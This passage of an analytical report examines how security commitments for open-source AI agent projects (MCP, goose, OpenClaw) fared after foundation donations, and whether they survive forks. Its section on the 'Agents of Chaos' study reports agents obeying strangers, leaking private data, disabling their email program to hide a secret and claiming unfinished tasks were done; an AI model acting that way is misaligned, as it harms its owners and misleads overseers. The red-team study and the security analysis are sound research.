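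Anthropic is probably right that MCP works as designed and that no filter could make an untrusted command safe. But "secure default" overstates the safety of a function that depends on every application developer knowing that nobody else must be able to reach it.

### Who answered, and who could have

OX took the problem to Anthropic, which answered. In April 2026, four months after the donation, OX still described MCP as "created and maintained by Anthropic". This was understandable because, as Tom's Hardware reported at the time, Anthropic was still responsible for maintaining the reference SDKs, although MCP was under the Linux Foundation's governance. Two weeks after OX published, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had issued no public statement of its own and hadn't responded to a request for comment. No published account of the dispute includes a reply from the AAIF or from MCP's maintainers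 as a group.

It isn't clear what the foundation could have done. The donation notice included a promise that the Linux Foundation "will not dictate the technical direction of MCP", and the AAIF's board has no say in it. As before the donation, someone who disagreed with Anthropic could have submitted a formal proposal to change the specification, and the Core Maintainers would have had to consider it publicly. The coverage doesn't mention anyone doing so. OX's recommendations went to Anthropic, which no longer had formal authority over the specification, though its employees may have had considerable influence.

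Anthropic would probably have given the same answer if it had kept MCP, because the behaviour was part of the design of the protocol it released in 2024. Other organisations gave OX much the same answer about their own products, according to flyingpenguin. LangChain said that checking untrusted input was the application author's job. FastMCP's maintainers said that the specification called for this behaviour. Google described it as a known issue in its coding agent, Gemini CLI, with no fix planned soon, and Cursor replied that the user must accept the change. Developers' shared view of what a local connection is for explains these replies better than the change of steward does.

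More narrowly, the dispute shows that donating MCP made it less clear who was responsible for its security. Before December 2025, a user with a security complaint knew which company to blame. Afterwards, the company that answered did not hold the MCP name, and the body that held it had agreed to stay out of technical decisions. The maintainers could have settled the matter by publishing a decision and the reasons for it. Their own rules expect the leads to explain their reasoning publicly.

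### What has changed since

Anthropic made one quick change. Nine days after OX first wrote, it edited a SECURITY.md file to advise caution when using STDIO adapters. The researchers said this "didn't fix anything", while Rees called it "a meaningful step". The warning helps developers who read the security policy before building something, but they were probably the least likely to make the mistake.

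According to VentureBeat, nobody had changed the protocol or added a protection to the official SDKs by 1 May 2026. Downstream projects made the fixes instead. OX lists LiteLLM, DocsGPT and Bisheng as patched, and VentureBeat adds Flowise. The status of Windsurf, a coding assistant that OX could attack without any action from the user, was still unconfirmed. Each patch fixes the vulnerability in only one product, so the next developer to build on the SDK starts with the same behaviour.

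MCP's security best practices for developers have since been updated for the protocol's 2026 redesign, and they still say that the STDIO transport "is not inherently vulnerable". But they also say that software offering to set up a local server with one click "MUST" show the user the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval before running it. This answers one of the complaints about coding assistants, that a user who clicks "accept" may not realise that the change will run a program. The rule is undated, so it may be older than the dispute. It also doesn't cover a web application whose visitors can influence the command. Sandboxing, which would limit the damage in both cases, is recommended ("SHOULD") but not required.

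The process for reporting security flaws in Model Context Protocol (MCP) has changed more than the code. An older MCP SDK policy named Anthropic as the SDK's maintainer and sent reports to the company's HackerOne programme. According to the matching policy for the reference servers, found in a copy of the MCP repository, Anthropic's bug bounty, a cash reward for finding flaws, applied only to the SDKs that Anthropic maintained. Under the newer Python SDK policy, people should report flaws through a private GitHub advisory instead, and MCP's project-wide security page extends this to the specification and every official SDK. That page doesn't mention a bounty.

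Someone who finds a flaw can now report it directly to the people who can fix the code, but no longer has a policy with a company's name behind it. The donation may not have caused this change, because these versions are undated, like those of the reference servers' policy, although one would expect a neutral project to remove a single company's name.

OX's report would probably fare no better under the new process. The page warns that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and makes anyone who runs a server with reduced permissions responsible for isolating it. Anthropic took this position in January, and it is now project policy. Anyone who disagrees can raise the issue in Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group, which is open to all, holds a monthly call, and whose scope includes process isolation for STDIO and security defaults shared between SDKs. The group can examine a problem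 and pass it on, but the maintainers responsible for that part of the project decide what to do.

### goose's change of address

goose kept its Block address until April 2026, when its code moved from the company's GitHub account to a new one called aaif-goose. Neale's notice to users is a few lines long. It tells programmers how to point their copies at the new address and warns of broken links, faulty redirects and problems with CI, the automated system that tests each change and often builds releases too. Such problems are normal in a move, but they can delay an urgent fix. The notice doesn't mention where to report a vulnerability, or who now holds the signing keys and the update channel.

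Scripts that still fetch code from Block's account depend on GitHub's redirect, which would stop working if Block created a new project under the old name. There is no reason to think Block would do this, but it keeps some control over where those scripts get their code until users update them.

Goose's most important default did not change, so its agent can still change and delete files without asking. Neale's assurance was accurate here, but it meant that a weak protection would stay weak. A foundation that leaves technical decisions to its projects preserves their poor defaults as well as their good ones.

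There are a few signs of change in who does the work. Surtani has moved from Block to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) as its chief technology officer. The AAIF's project page for *goose* describes one maintainer, Abhijay Jain, as a grant recipient, so at least one person has had grant support, either in addition to a Block salary or instead of one. The page doesn't specify the size of the grant, who paid it or whether it covers security work.

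The same page gives goose a health score of 83, which it labels "Healthy", and counts 4,280 contributors from 914 organisations. The score combines the state of the maintainers, security and development activity, so strong activity could hide slow handling of vulnerability reports. The contributor totals don't separate the periods before and after the donation, and goose's first commit was in August 2024, so many of those people may have contributed only while Block was in charge.

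In the less than a year since the donations, neither project has fallen apart, goose has kept its permissive default, and MCP has kept its STDIO design through a public dispute. That is too little time to separate the effects of the donations from changes that were coming anyway, especially because agent software changes so fast. Anthropic was still maintaining MCP's reference SDKs in April 2026, when OX published, so the dispute tested how a donated project behaves while the donor is still doing much of the work. A harder test would come if Anthropic or Block moved its engineers to something else, and neither company said in its donation announcement how many engineers it would keep on the project or for how long.

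## What became of OpenClaw's security promises after its founder joined OpenAI?

MCP and goose each had a company behind them before they had a foundation, but OpenClaw had only its founder, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who started it as a weekend project in November 2025. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on its user's own machine and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can clear an inbox, run commands and write to strangers. About 388,000 people had starred the project (GitHub's version of a bookmark) by 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

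Steinberger announced on 14 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" and that OpenAI would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger said that OpenAI already sponsored the project and had "made strong commitments to enable me to dedicate my time to it" (Help Net Security, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*). In these statements both men promised that OpenClaw would stay open source, but neither promised anything about fixing its flaws.

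Many OpenClaw installations needed fixing. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 that were open to the public on 31 January, according to SecurityWeek. The security company AISLE put the figure at more than 42,000 a couple of weeks later.

Steinberger's move to OpenAI in February formally changed very little. He still ran the project, but he now worked for a company that makes its own agents. The OpenClaw Foundation followed in July.

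### What the foundation promised

In its launch announcement, OpenClaw describes the foundation as a 501(c)(3), an American charity, that exists to keep the software "MIT licensed, open, and independent". Its job is "good governance, stable funding, and paying the people who keep the claws alive". These promises concern ownership and money. The licence does let users fork the code, but the announcement contains no commitment to fix reported flaws, support old versions or keep any protective setting. It mentions security only when describing what partners are contributing. Tencent, for example, has assigned full-time maintainers to security and stability and set up a direct line to its internal security team for sharing vulnerabilities.

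The foundation's bylaws could still include a security duty, but no bylaws, charter or full list of directors appear to be public. Press reports at the launch mentioned a charter and a technical steering committee, and named one outside board member, the investor David Morin. The charters of KernelCI and OpenSearch are public, and both make a security policy optional. OpenClaw's users can't check whether the foundation requires one, how many votes it would take to change the rules, or whether anyone outside the foundation would have to agree.

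The announcement also doesn't list the foundation's assets. Steinberger may have transferred the trademark, domain, signing keys and npm account, or only some of them.

### Who decides and who pays

The foundation said in its announcement, "Peter built this thing, and Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The person who knows the reason for each security default has therefore stayed, and users avoided the usual handover problem of a successor who doesn't know about the old promises. It also means that one person, who works for OpenAI, can change those promises.

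The foundation also names OpenAI as one of its four major donors, alongside the University of Michigan, which is the largest, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company. Besides money, OpenAI contributes inference (the computing needed to run language models) and Codex Security, a tool for finding flaws. Steinberger leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on what the foundation calls "shared product improvements". In September, the software company Red Hat also became a sponsor (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

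OpenAI can influence OpenClaw through its donations and through Steinberger's job. The foundation wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral home for a project that works with every lab's models. But OpenAI competes with most of those labs, and when Altman hired Steinberger, he said he expected this kind of work to become "core to our product offerings". The foundation says OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent. The terms of that commitment don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has an end date or what would happen if OpenAI broke it.

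There is no sign that OpenAI has used its position to weaken OpenClaw's security, and it has paid for much of the improvement. The more likely risk is that OpenClaw will come to depend on OpenAI's products for its security. In spring 2026, Steinberger recommended plugging OpenAI's Codex into OpenClaw when using GPT models, because users then get Guardian, a Codex feature that checks actions one at a time. Guardian offers real protection, but it is part of Codex rather than OpenClaw. If the best safeguards keep arriving this way, users of other companies' models could end up with a less safe OpenClaw, even if nobody intended it.

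The foundation's first full-time staff included six engineers and four people in operations, none with a security title in the announcement. In February, OpenClaw's security policy had named Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security firm, as responsible for security and trust. O'Reilly isn't on the July staff list and may well have continued as a volunteer. But the project's current instructions for reporting flaws give only an email address.

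### A policy that grew more precise

OpenClaw's early security policy survives in third-party copies, one dated 8 February 2026, a week before the OpenAI announcement. The maintainers promised little in it, saying they wanted to fix issues "quickly" but setting no deadline. OpenClaw was then "a labor of love" with no bug bounty and no budget to pay for reports. In the fuller copy, the maintainers asked researchers for eight things, including a technical reproduction and advice on how to fix the problem, and warned that reports lacking the main ones would go to the back of the queue.

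Later versions are much longer. The main changes are these:

| Subject | Early policy, February 2026 | Project documentation, autumn 2026 |
| - | - | - |
| Prompt injection | Out of scope | Out of scope unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox |
| Bug bounty | None | None mentioned; researchers receive credit |
| Deadline for fixes | None | None |
| Shared use | No rule | One user, or a team whose members trust each other |
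| Running commands | No default stated | Allowed without asking the user |

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Under the February wording, maintainers could have dismissed any report that involved it, even if the hidden text led the agent to break out of a sandbox. A later copy of OpenClaw's policy modestly strengthened the promise by excluding only attacks that consist entirely of prompt injection, and the current documentation, *Security trust model*, keeps this narrower exclusion.

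But how much the promise covers depends on the default settings. In the standard setup for a single user, OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which the documentation describes as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". The later copy of the policy adds that the sandbox is off by default. If a malicious email caused the agent to upload a folder of tax records, the attack would bypass no sandbox or approval step, so the maintainers would close a report about it without action. The same attack on a locked-down installation might count as a vulnerability, so looser defaults reduce the number of attacks that the project counts as vulnerabilities.

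There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. No one knows how to make a language model reliably ignore hidden instructions, so a promise to fix every prompt injection would be impossible to keep. The documentation tells operators to assume that attackers can manipulate the model, and to limit first who can talk to the agent and then what it can do. Steinberger told GitHub that balancing convenience against "something that is safe enough as a default" is hard, and users did complain about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace. Still, OpenClaw's makers chose the permissive default, as goose's did, and both projects kept it under a foundation.

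Other defaults are stricter, and OpenClaw's security overview describes them as "conservative". The gateway, the program that connects the agent to everything else, normally accepts connections only from the same machine. On most channels, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. The overview also lists exceptions. For example, container images, which are ready-made packages for running OpenClaw on servers, accept outside connections by default.

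The permitted uses have also widened. In May 2026, the OpenClaw documentation assumed a personal assistant with one trusted operator. By July, OpenClaw also supported teams whose members trust each other. Under the current defaults, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on its gateway, including other users' transcripts. This is harmless when one person runs several agents, but in an office, an assistant with access to a shared channel might read the head of personnel's transcripts.

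OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, was meant for such teams. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it brought stronger sandboxing, approval controls and role-based permissions. But the project's documentation describes the roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation", meaning that they don't protect one user from another who is hostile. A new sandbox for untrusted code was off by default, and the new store for passwords and keys didn't encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register. The new protections therefore mostly help organisations that have someone to switch them on.

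### 1,309 reports in sixteen weeks

OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, published the fullest account of the project's security record, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, in spring 2026, before the foundation's formal launch. He counted 1,309 security advisories on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, they published 14 and closed 95.

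Steinberger blames the invalid reports on AI tools that write plausible nonsense, and on researchers who treat a flaw in a famous project as "a career trophy". His post gives persuasive examples, including reports that listed the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it is designed to run them. Other projects had the same trouble. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January after a flood of worthless reports.

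The figure of 746 should be treated with caution, though, because the maintainers who closed the reports also wrote the rules for closing them. Steinberger wrote that the project needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox", and that SECURITY.md became that tool. Some of the reports were surely rubbish, but others may have described real harm to users that the policy defines as expected behaviour, like the tax records above. An outsider would have to reread a sample of the closed reports to estimate how many, and nobody seems to have done so.

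The 535 published advisories are better evidence of work done. AISLE counted 73 in mid-February, so about six-sevenths came out after Steinberger joined OpenAI. The project kept publishing advisories after its founder took a job elsewhere, when users of a one-person project might reasonably fear that work would stop. Steinberger's list of fixed flaws includes faulty logins, ways out of the sandbox and mistakes in the approval step. Some fixes removed features from ordinary users to block attacks that only shared installations face.

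The project has published 535 advisories, but nothing it has published gives the time from report to fix. Maintainers may have fixed most flaws within days, or some users may have waited two months.

### Releases, support and an outside audit

OpenClaw also changed how it publishes releases. Steinberger used to do it alone, but by spring 2026 a foundation employee took part in each release, with scripted steps and a sign-off. Involving a second person makes it harder for someone with a stolen password, or a tired founder, to send bad code to everyone who updates. The project also ran complete tests of the agent's behaviour on every proposed change. Two releases in late April still went badly enough that Steinberger wrote a post titled *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*.

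The early policy had no support period. In mid-2026 the project began a monthly "extended-stable" line for users who want security fixes without new features. OpenClaw supports each of these releases until the next one comes out, and for at least a month. This is the clearest new safety commitment in OpenClaw's history, but the guaranteed month is much shorter than the six months of support promised for the old version of MCP's TypeScript library. Users must also choose the line, and the basic installation command doesn't keep them on it. Someone who misses the second command, which does, may believe they are still on extended-stable when later updates come from another line. The maintainers describe extended-stable as a step towards official long-term support, which they have yet to define.

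The project's first large outside audit followed in September. The security firm Trail of Bits found 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: two high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. The maintainers fixed all those that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the latter on the monthly line. These figures come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own post.

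Several of the flaws involved permissions that change or get lost while an agent is working. When an agent handed part of a request to another step, limits on the first step did not always carry over to the second. Sometimes OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on a different one. If an operator withdrew someone's access during a long task, the task could continue as before. This last problem is especially awkward for agents, since people leave them running for hours and may withdraw access because the agent is doing something wrong.

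The Trail of Bits audit is fairly reassuring. It combined AI-assisted searching with human review and found nothing critical, after hundreds of earlier advisories. But it could cover only the code as it stood that summer. And because running commands without approval is a deliberate choice rather than a bug, the audit left the permissive defaults unchanged.

No published foundation rule required OpenClaw to have this audit, whereas the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's rules might have. OpenClaw got it through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. According to OpenAI, security engineers in the programme check findings before passing them to maintainers, then help with the repairs. The programme covered 19 open source projects in its first week, in June, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), so OpenClaw might have qualified without a foundation. It is unclear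 who would pay for a second audit.

### *Agents of Chaos* and the disabled safeguards

The best-known test of OpenClaw took place in the weeks around Steinberger's move. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email accounts and access to a shared Discord server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Many of the researchers did not own the agents they talked to.

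The paper describes eleven cases where something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, and accepted someone posing as their owner. Unsafe habits spread from one agent to another. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. Five other attempts failed, including one to get an agent to help forge emails.

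In his spring post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger objected that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents administrator rights and wide command-line access without a sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He added that each OpenClaw agent is meant for one trusted person, so anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its powers with them. According to Steinberger, the researchers have since acknowledged in the paper that the guardrails were off, but the headlines have not changed.

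He is partly right. Shapira and colleagues say that they chose to give the agents unrestricted command-line access, give some of them administrator rights and leave their tools unrestricted, and that these were not OpenClaw's defaults. They also exposed the agents to hostile strangers, which the documentation now warns against.

The objection is weaker on sandboxing and commands. OpenClaw's own documents show that the sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, and that the agent runs commands without asking. The experiment was in one respect safer than a normal installation, because Shapira and colleagues kept the agents on separate machines, whereas OpenClaw on a personal computer could by default reach all the files and passwords there. Limiting the agent to one trusted user doesn't protect it from strangers either, because anyone can email an agent that reads email. The project's documentation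 now describes the typical failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", which also describes several of the paper's cases.

The study covered eleven cases and six agents, enough to show that such failures happen but not how often. It tested OpenClaw at about the time its founder changed employers, so it could have been a useful baseline. Repeating it now, once with the researchers' settings and once with the defaults, would show more about OpenClaw's progress than the advisory counts do. The models have improved a great deal since February, so a fair repeat would also have to run the old ones.

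### Did the foundation make the difference?

OpenClaw is safer in late 2026 than it was in January. It has had a foundation since July, but the order of events makes it hard to credit the foundation with most of the improvement.

| Improvement | When | Who did it or paid for it |
| - | - | - |
| Strangers need a pairing code | January | The project, before OpenAI or the foundation |
| 535 published advisories | January to April | Maintainers, most of them with other jobs, helped by several companies |
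| Second person for each release | By spring | A foundation employee |
| Monthly extended-stable line | Mid-2026 | The project, around the time of the launch |
| Trail of Bits audit | Reported in September | OpenAI's programme |

According to AISLE, OpenClaw switched from open access to pairing in January, when Steinberger had no employer or board to answer to. Pairing is probably OpenClaw's most valuable default. The maintainers had also fixed the web page flaw that the University of Toronto warned about, in a release whose version number corresponds to 29 January.

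Attention explains much of what happened next. Tens of thousands of exposed machines attracted researchers, whose reports, good and bad, forced the maintainers to build a process for handling them. Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, started working on OpenClaw's security to get Steinberger's attention after being ignored. Steinberger later wrote that incoming reports had dropped because the system was harder to attack. The drop may also be partly due to fewer people looking for flaws, since Franzen puts the peak of public interest in March.

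Outside support, mainly labour, also helped. Nvidia lent engineers, Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, OpenAI gave tools and computing, and GitHub's fund for securing open source trained the maintainers. Most of this help began before July. Age must have played a part too, since a program written in a hurry has many flaws that are easy to find, and the first thousand reports will find most of them. A two-year-old OpenClaw would probably be safer than a new one under almost any steward who kept working on it.

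The argument for the foundation is that it turned temporary help into jobs. Volunteers who "take calls at stupid hours", as Steinberger put it, eventually stop. A charity can hire people and accept a university's donation, which would have been awkward for one man running a popular hobby project. The foundation already had at least one employee in the spring, so its July launch isn't a clear dividing line. One improvement, the second sign-off on releases, can be traced directly to the foundation, and the monthly releases may be another. A project needs paid staff to keep up both practices.

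Attention and outside labour probably produced most of the improvement up to April, and the foundation's main contribution is to make it more likely to last, though there are only a few months of evidence for that second claim. In November 2026 OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, still made the decisions, its donors were still giving, and large companies had products that depended on it. If OpenAI ended its donations, or wanted Steinberger to work only on Claw Labs, the foundation would have to drop some of its work, and none of its published promises would prevent it from cutting security first.

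## Do safety commitments carry over to forks?

Users who dislike what the OpenClaw Foundation does with its project can fork the code, a right that supporters of open source often treat as the last defence against a bad steward. Forking protects the code but not most safety commitments, because these depend on particular people doing particular work, and those people don't automatically join the fork.

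### What a fork starts with

A new fork contains all of upstream's code, its licence and any unfixed flaws. It also contains a copy of SECURITY.md, which can mislead users because it gives upstream's address for reports until someone edits it. Upstream's maintainers have no duty to fix flaws in the fork. The forker does not get upstream's staff or any of its other assets.

Forks can also lose early warning of security flaws. Maintainers often tell a few trusted companies about a serious flaw before they publish it, so that fixes are ready when attackers find out. Redis, a widely used database that keeps its data in memory, may give "a short list of vendors" early notice of critical flaws under a temporary embargo, according to its *SECURITY.md*. A fork has no right to a place on such a list. Even friendly downstream projects can be left out. The people who packaged Firefox for Debian, a volunteer-run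 version of Linux, complained on Mozilla's bug tracker that they had "no access to the security bugs".

A fork can be safer than the original project, because the original sometimes stops issuing fixes. Users then depend on a fork such as reload4j, which continues an old version of the logging library Log4j.

### Licences reach forks, but they govern code

A licence is the only document that legally carries over to every fork. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache require little beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code under the same licence. If an agent used the GPL, users could see what a vendor had changed in its edition, but the vendor could still remove the approval prompt as long as it published the modified code. The ordinary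 GPL also doesn't require a company to share its changes if it only runs the modified version on its own servers, as several sellers of OpenClaw services do.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are meant to govern how people use a model. BigScience, an open research collaboration, wrote one in May 2022 for its language model BLOOM. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces the text, which covers the models "and their derivatives". Unlike permissive and copyleft licences, it therefore restricts how people use modified copies as well as the original.

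RAIL terms are a poor fit for open source agents for two reasons. First, the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition bars licences from restricting the fields in which people may use a program. An agent with RAIL terms would therefore not count as open source, and would probably fail the licence requirement in OpenSSF's Baseline. Second, RAIL terms forbid harmful uses, such as surveillance, whereas most safety commitments are promises to do work, such as answering vulnerability reports. A licence could forbid distributing an agent with its approval prompt off, but this would also prohibit forks that had replaced the prompt with something better, such as a sandbox.

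RAIL terms are fairly common for AI models. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) puts their share on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, at 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open source licences. The RAIL category is broad and includes the licences of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that OpenRAIL licences, a narrower group, covered only 0.54% of the site's model repositories in September 2022. The two counts are not comparable enough to give a growth rate.

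Little is known about whether users obey the terms, and *New Tools are Needed* argues that the means to check don't exist yet. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes some enforcement by Hugging Face, which removed two models related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence to explain the removals, but Hugging Face could apply the terms only to copies on its own servers. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) concludes that RAIL licences work better for setting norms than as binding contracts. This seems right for agents too, because a copyright holder would have to notice the breach and be willing to sue. The fork's users, who bear the risk, would normally have no claim under the licence.

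### Withholding the name

A trademark owner can't stop a fork, but can refuse to let it use the name. Mozilla's dispute with Debian is the best-known example, although Debian's browser was hardly a fork. Willis (2016) explains in *The end of the Iceweasel Age* that Debian rebuilt Firefox with small changes. Mozilla's policy in 2004 allowed the Firefox logo only on versions that left the search engines, extensions and other details unchanged, and required approval for any other modification. Debian needed modifications, including a link to its own system for installing updates. It also rejected the idea of a special licence, because its guidelines forbid terms that its users can't pass on. In 2006, after Mozilla's Mike Connor filed a bug report about the name, Debian renamed the browser Iceweasel.

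The dispute was partly about security. Debian supported each stable release for about two years, but Mozilla stopped issuing security fixes for a version after about half a year, a Debian developer complained in grep.be's *On Firefo^WIceWeasel*. Debian's packagers therefore adapted newer fixes to the old versions. Mozilla objected to this early in the dispute and wanted Debian to submit patches for approval, according to Internet News' *Debian Fights Mozilla's Fire, Thunder With 'Ice'*. Mozilla had a legitimate interest in stopping others from shipping a broken browser under its name, but its rule interfered with Debian's security promise to its users. Debian had to give up the Firefox name to keep that promise.

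Debian and Mozilla settled in 2016. By then Mozilla's policy was to object only to "significant functional changes". Mozilla had also started Extended Support Releases, which get fixes for longer, and Debian agreed to follow them. Mozilla acknowledged that Debian's patches didn't harm quality, but there was no contract, so Mozilla could later change its mind.

Kubernetes shows how a trademark could support a safety commitment. The CNCF lets a company call its version "Certified Kubernetes" only if the version passes a public set of tests, and the company must certify newer versions to keep the label. The tests check that the software behaves consistently across vendors and are not a security audit. But an agent foundation could use a similar scheme to test default settings, and refuse its name to any version that, for example, accepts messages from strangers by default. It could enforce this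 itself, without waiting for users to sue. The scheme would only influence vendors that want the name, and companies already sell editions of OpenClaw under other names (AutoClaw, QClaw and KimiClaw).

### How many forks get the fixes

Most GitHub forks are not independent projects. Outsiders usually create a fork to prepare a contribution, and many never touch it again. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 5.8 million forks of 2,000 popular projects. Only 3,820, or about one in 1,500, met their test for active development: a commit in the past year, at least ten stars and at least 100 commits of the fork's own.

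*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) started from 7,162 projects with known flaws and traced the commits that introduced and fixed each flaw through a large archive of public code. A fork counted as vulnerable if it had the first commit but not the second. The study found 2.2 million forks with vulnerable code somewhere in their own history, and 1.7 million of these, or 77.7%, still lacked a known fix in their latest version. But only 1,364 of the 1.7 million had more than 100 stars and more than ten forks of their own. The rest were mostly copies with few or no users.

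The researchers then checked 195 cases by hand, each pairing a fork with a serious flaw. The cases came from 41 popular forks with fairly recent activity. The fix was missing in 135 cases (69%), and in the other 60 the fork had fixed the flaw in a way the search hadn't recognised. One fork supplied 100 of the 195 cases, but leaving out the two most affected forks only lowered the share with missing fixes to 60%. Because the sample included only forks that already seemed to lack a fix, it can't show what proportion of active forks are unpatched. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaws.

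Of 13 responses from fork maintainers, nine confirmed the flaw and four rejected it. The maintainers of Sony's Linux fork for its Xperia phones fixed theirs within days. Most of those who replied accepted that their fork was vulnerable but lacked the people to deal with it. Many forks apparently go unpatched because of this labour shortage, which a legal duty to patch wouldn't fix.

Zhu and colleagues measured how long 33,767 commits took to go from being written, through acceptance upstream, to reaching the last fork that adopted them. The median was 3.17 days, and a tenth took more than 50 days. Of the total time, 72.9% passed after upstream had accepted a change but before forks pulled it in. These figures understate the delays because they leave out fixes that never reach a fork. They also cover all kinds of changes, and security fixes may reach forks faster.

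Forks of cryptocurrency software do worse, even though their flaws can cost people money directly. *BlockScope* (2022) compared how long Bitcoin, Ethereum and their forks took to release selected patches:

| Project | How fast it released the patches |
| - | - |
| Bitcoin | 80% within 200 days, all within 300 |
| DigiByte | About as fast as Bitcoin |
| Qtum | Slower than DigiByte, but faster than the other Bitcoin forks |
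| Bitcoin Cash, Litecoin, Bitcoin Gold | Less than 20% within 200 days |
| Dash | 80% only after more than 800 days |
| Ethereum | All within 22 days |
| Ethereum's forks, taken together | More than 80% within 200 days |

The Ethereum figures are based on only six flaws. The differences among Bitcoin's forks are more informative, because the forks began with much the same code and their developers could all read Bitcoin's public fixes. DigiByte's pace shows that a fork could keep up.

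Fixes made in forks also don't reach other copies. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 153 cases in which a fork had made a security-related change that another repository seemed to lack, and judged that 83 left a potential vulnerability. They also describe a 2025 flaw in a family of Rust libraries for unpacking archive files. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, had no active maintainer and wasn't going to get a patch. Nobody had warned its users that maintenance had stopped, and they had to move to another fork.

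### Two AutoGens and five package names

AutoGen is a framework for building groups of AI agents that work together. Microsoft developed it, but in November 2024 its creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, moved their work to a new organisation and renamed it AG2. Microsoft kept the GitHub repository, where most people would look for the official version. AG2 had the package names and told users to install its software as `pyautogen`, the name AutoGen had used, or `autogen`.

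Microsoft told AutoGen users that it could no longer publish to the `pyautogen` package because of "a change to package ownership that was done without our involvement". Many of Microsoft's maintainers could also no longer read or post in the project's old Discord chat. Microsoft began publishing under new names, so anyone who kept updating the old package was now trusting different people without having chosen to. The new publishers had created AutoGen, and there is no sign that users came to harm. But a hostile group with the same control over the package could have sent its code to the same machines.

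Microsoft later recovered `pyautogen`. "We have regained admin access to this package," reads the README of Microsoft's *pyautogen*. The package index still had a page with AG2's description in May 2026, which presents `pyautogen` as another name for AG2. The names now work roughly as follows:

| Package name | What it installs | Publisher |
| - | - | - |
| `autogen-agentchat` | Microsoft's AutoGen | Microsoft |
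| `pyautogen` | Microsoft's AutoGen, according to its README; AG2, according to AG2's older description | Microsoft, since it regained access |
| `autogen` | The classic code that AG2 took over | AG2 |
| `ag2-classic` | The same classic code | AG2 |
| `ag2` | AG2 version 1.0, which classic programs can't use without changes | AG2 |

Responsibility for fixing flaws is split in the same way, and each steward answers only for its own packages. AG2 promises "security and critical bug fixes only" for the classic code. According to theorydelta, a guide for developers, Microsoft has moved on to a successor, Agent Framework, AutoGen is in maintenance mode, and most developers haven't seen the announcement. Maintenance mode usually means some fixes and no new features. So the original project and its fork have both made the old AutoGen code a low priority.

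Even a fix that AG2 publishes may not reach the people who need it. pepy.tech's *autogen*, a page of download statistics, recorded 187,346 downloads of that package in 30 days in mid-2026. The latest version was 0.13.1, but over the previous quarter, version 0.9.9 accounted for a third of downloads and version 0.3.0, from around the time of the split, for another 17.7%. Automated tests inflate these totals, so they don't show how many people use the package. But many systems have clearly pinned an old version and won't receive later fixes until somebody changes that setting.

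### Redis and Valkey

Valkey is a much better example of a fork whose maintainers look after its users. In March 2024 the company behind Redis dropped the project's permissive licence, and the Linux Foundation began hosting Valkey, a fork that kept that licence. Amazon, Google and Oracle backed the fork from the start.

Researchers kept reporting flaws to Redis rather than to Valkey, its fork, and Valkey's maintainers copied the fixes across. In *What's the CVE story for valkey ?*, eric-desrochers pointed out that Valkey had fixed one such flaw from 2024 but had published no advisory, so the public record listed only Redis as vulnerable. Someone on the Valkey side replied that they had "missed sending security advisories" and would start. Until then, a company that scanned its systems against published advisories could have run a vulnerable version of Valkey without getting an alert.

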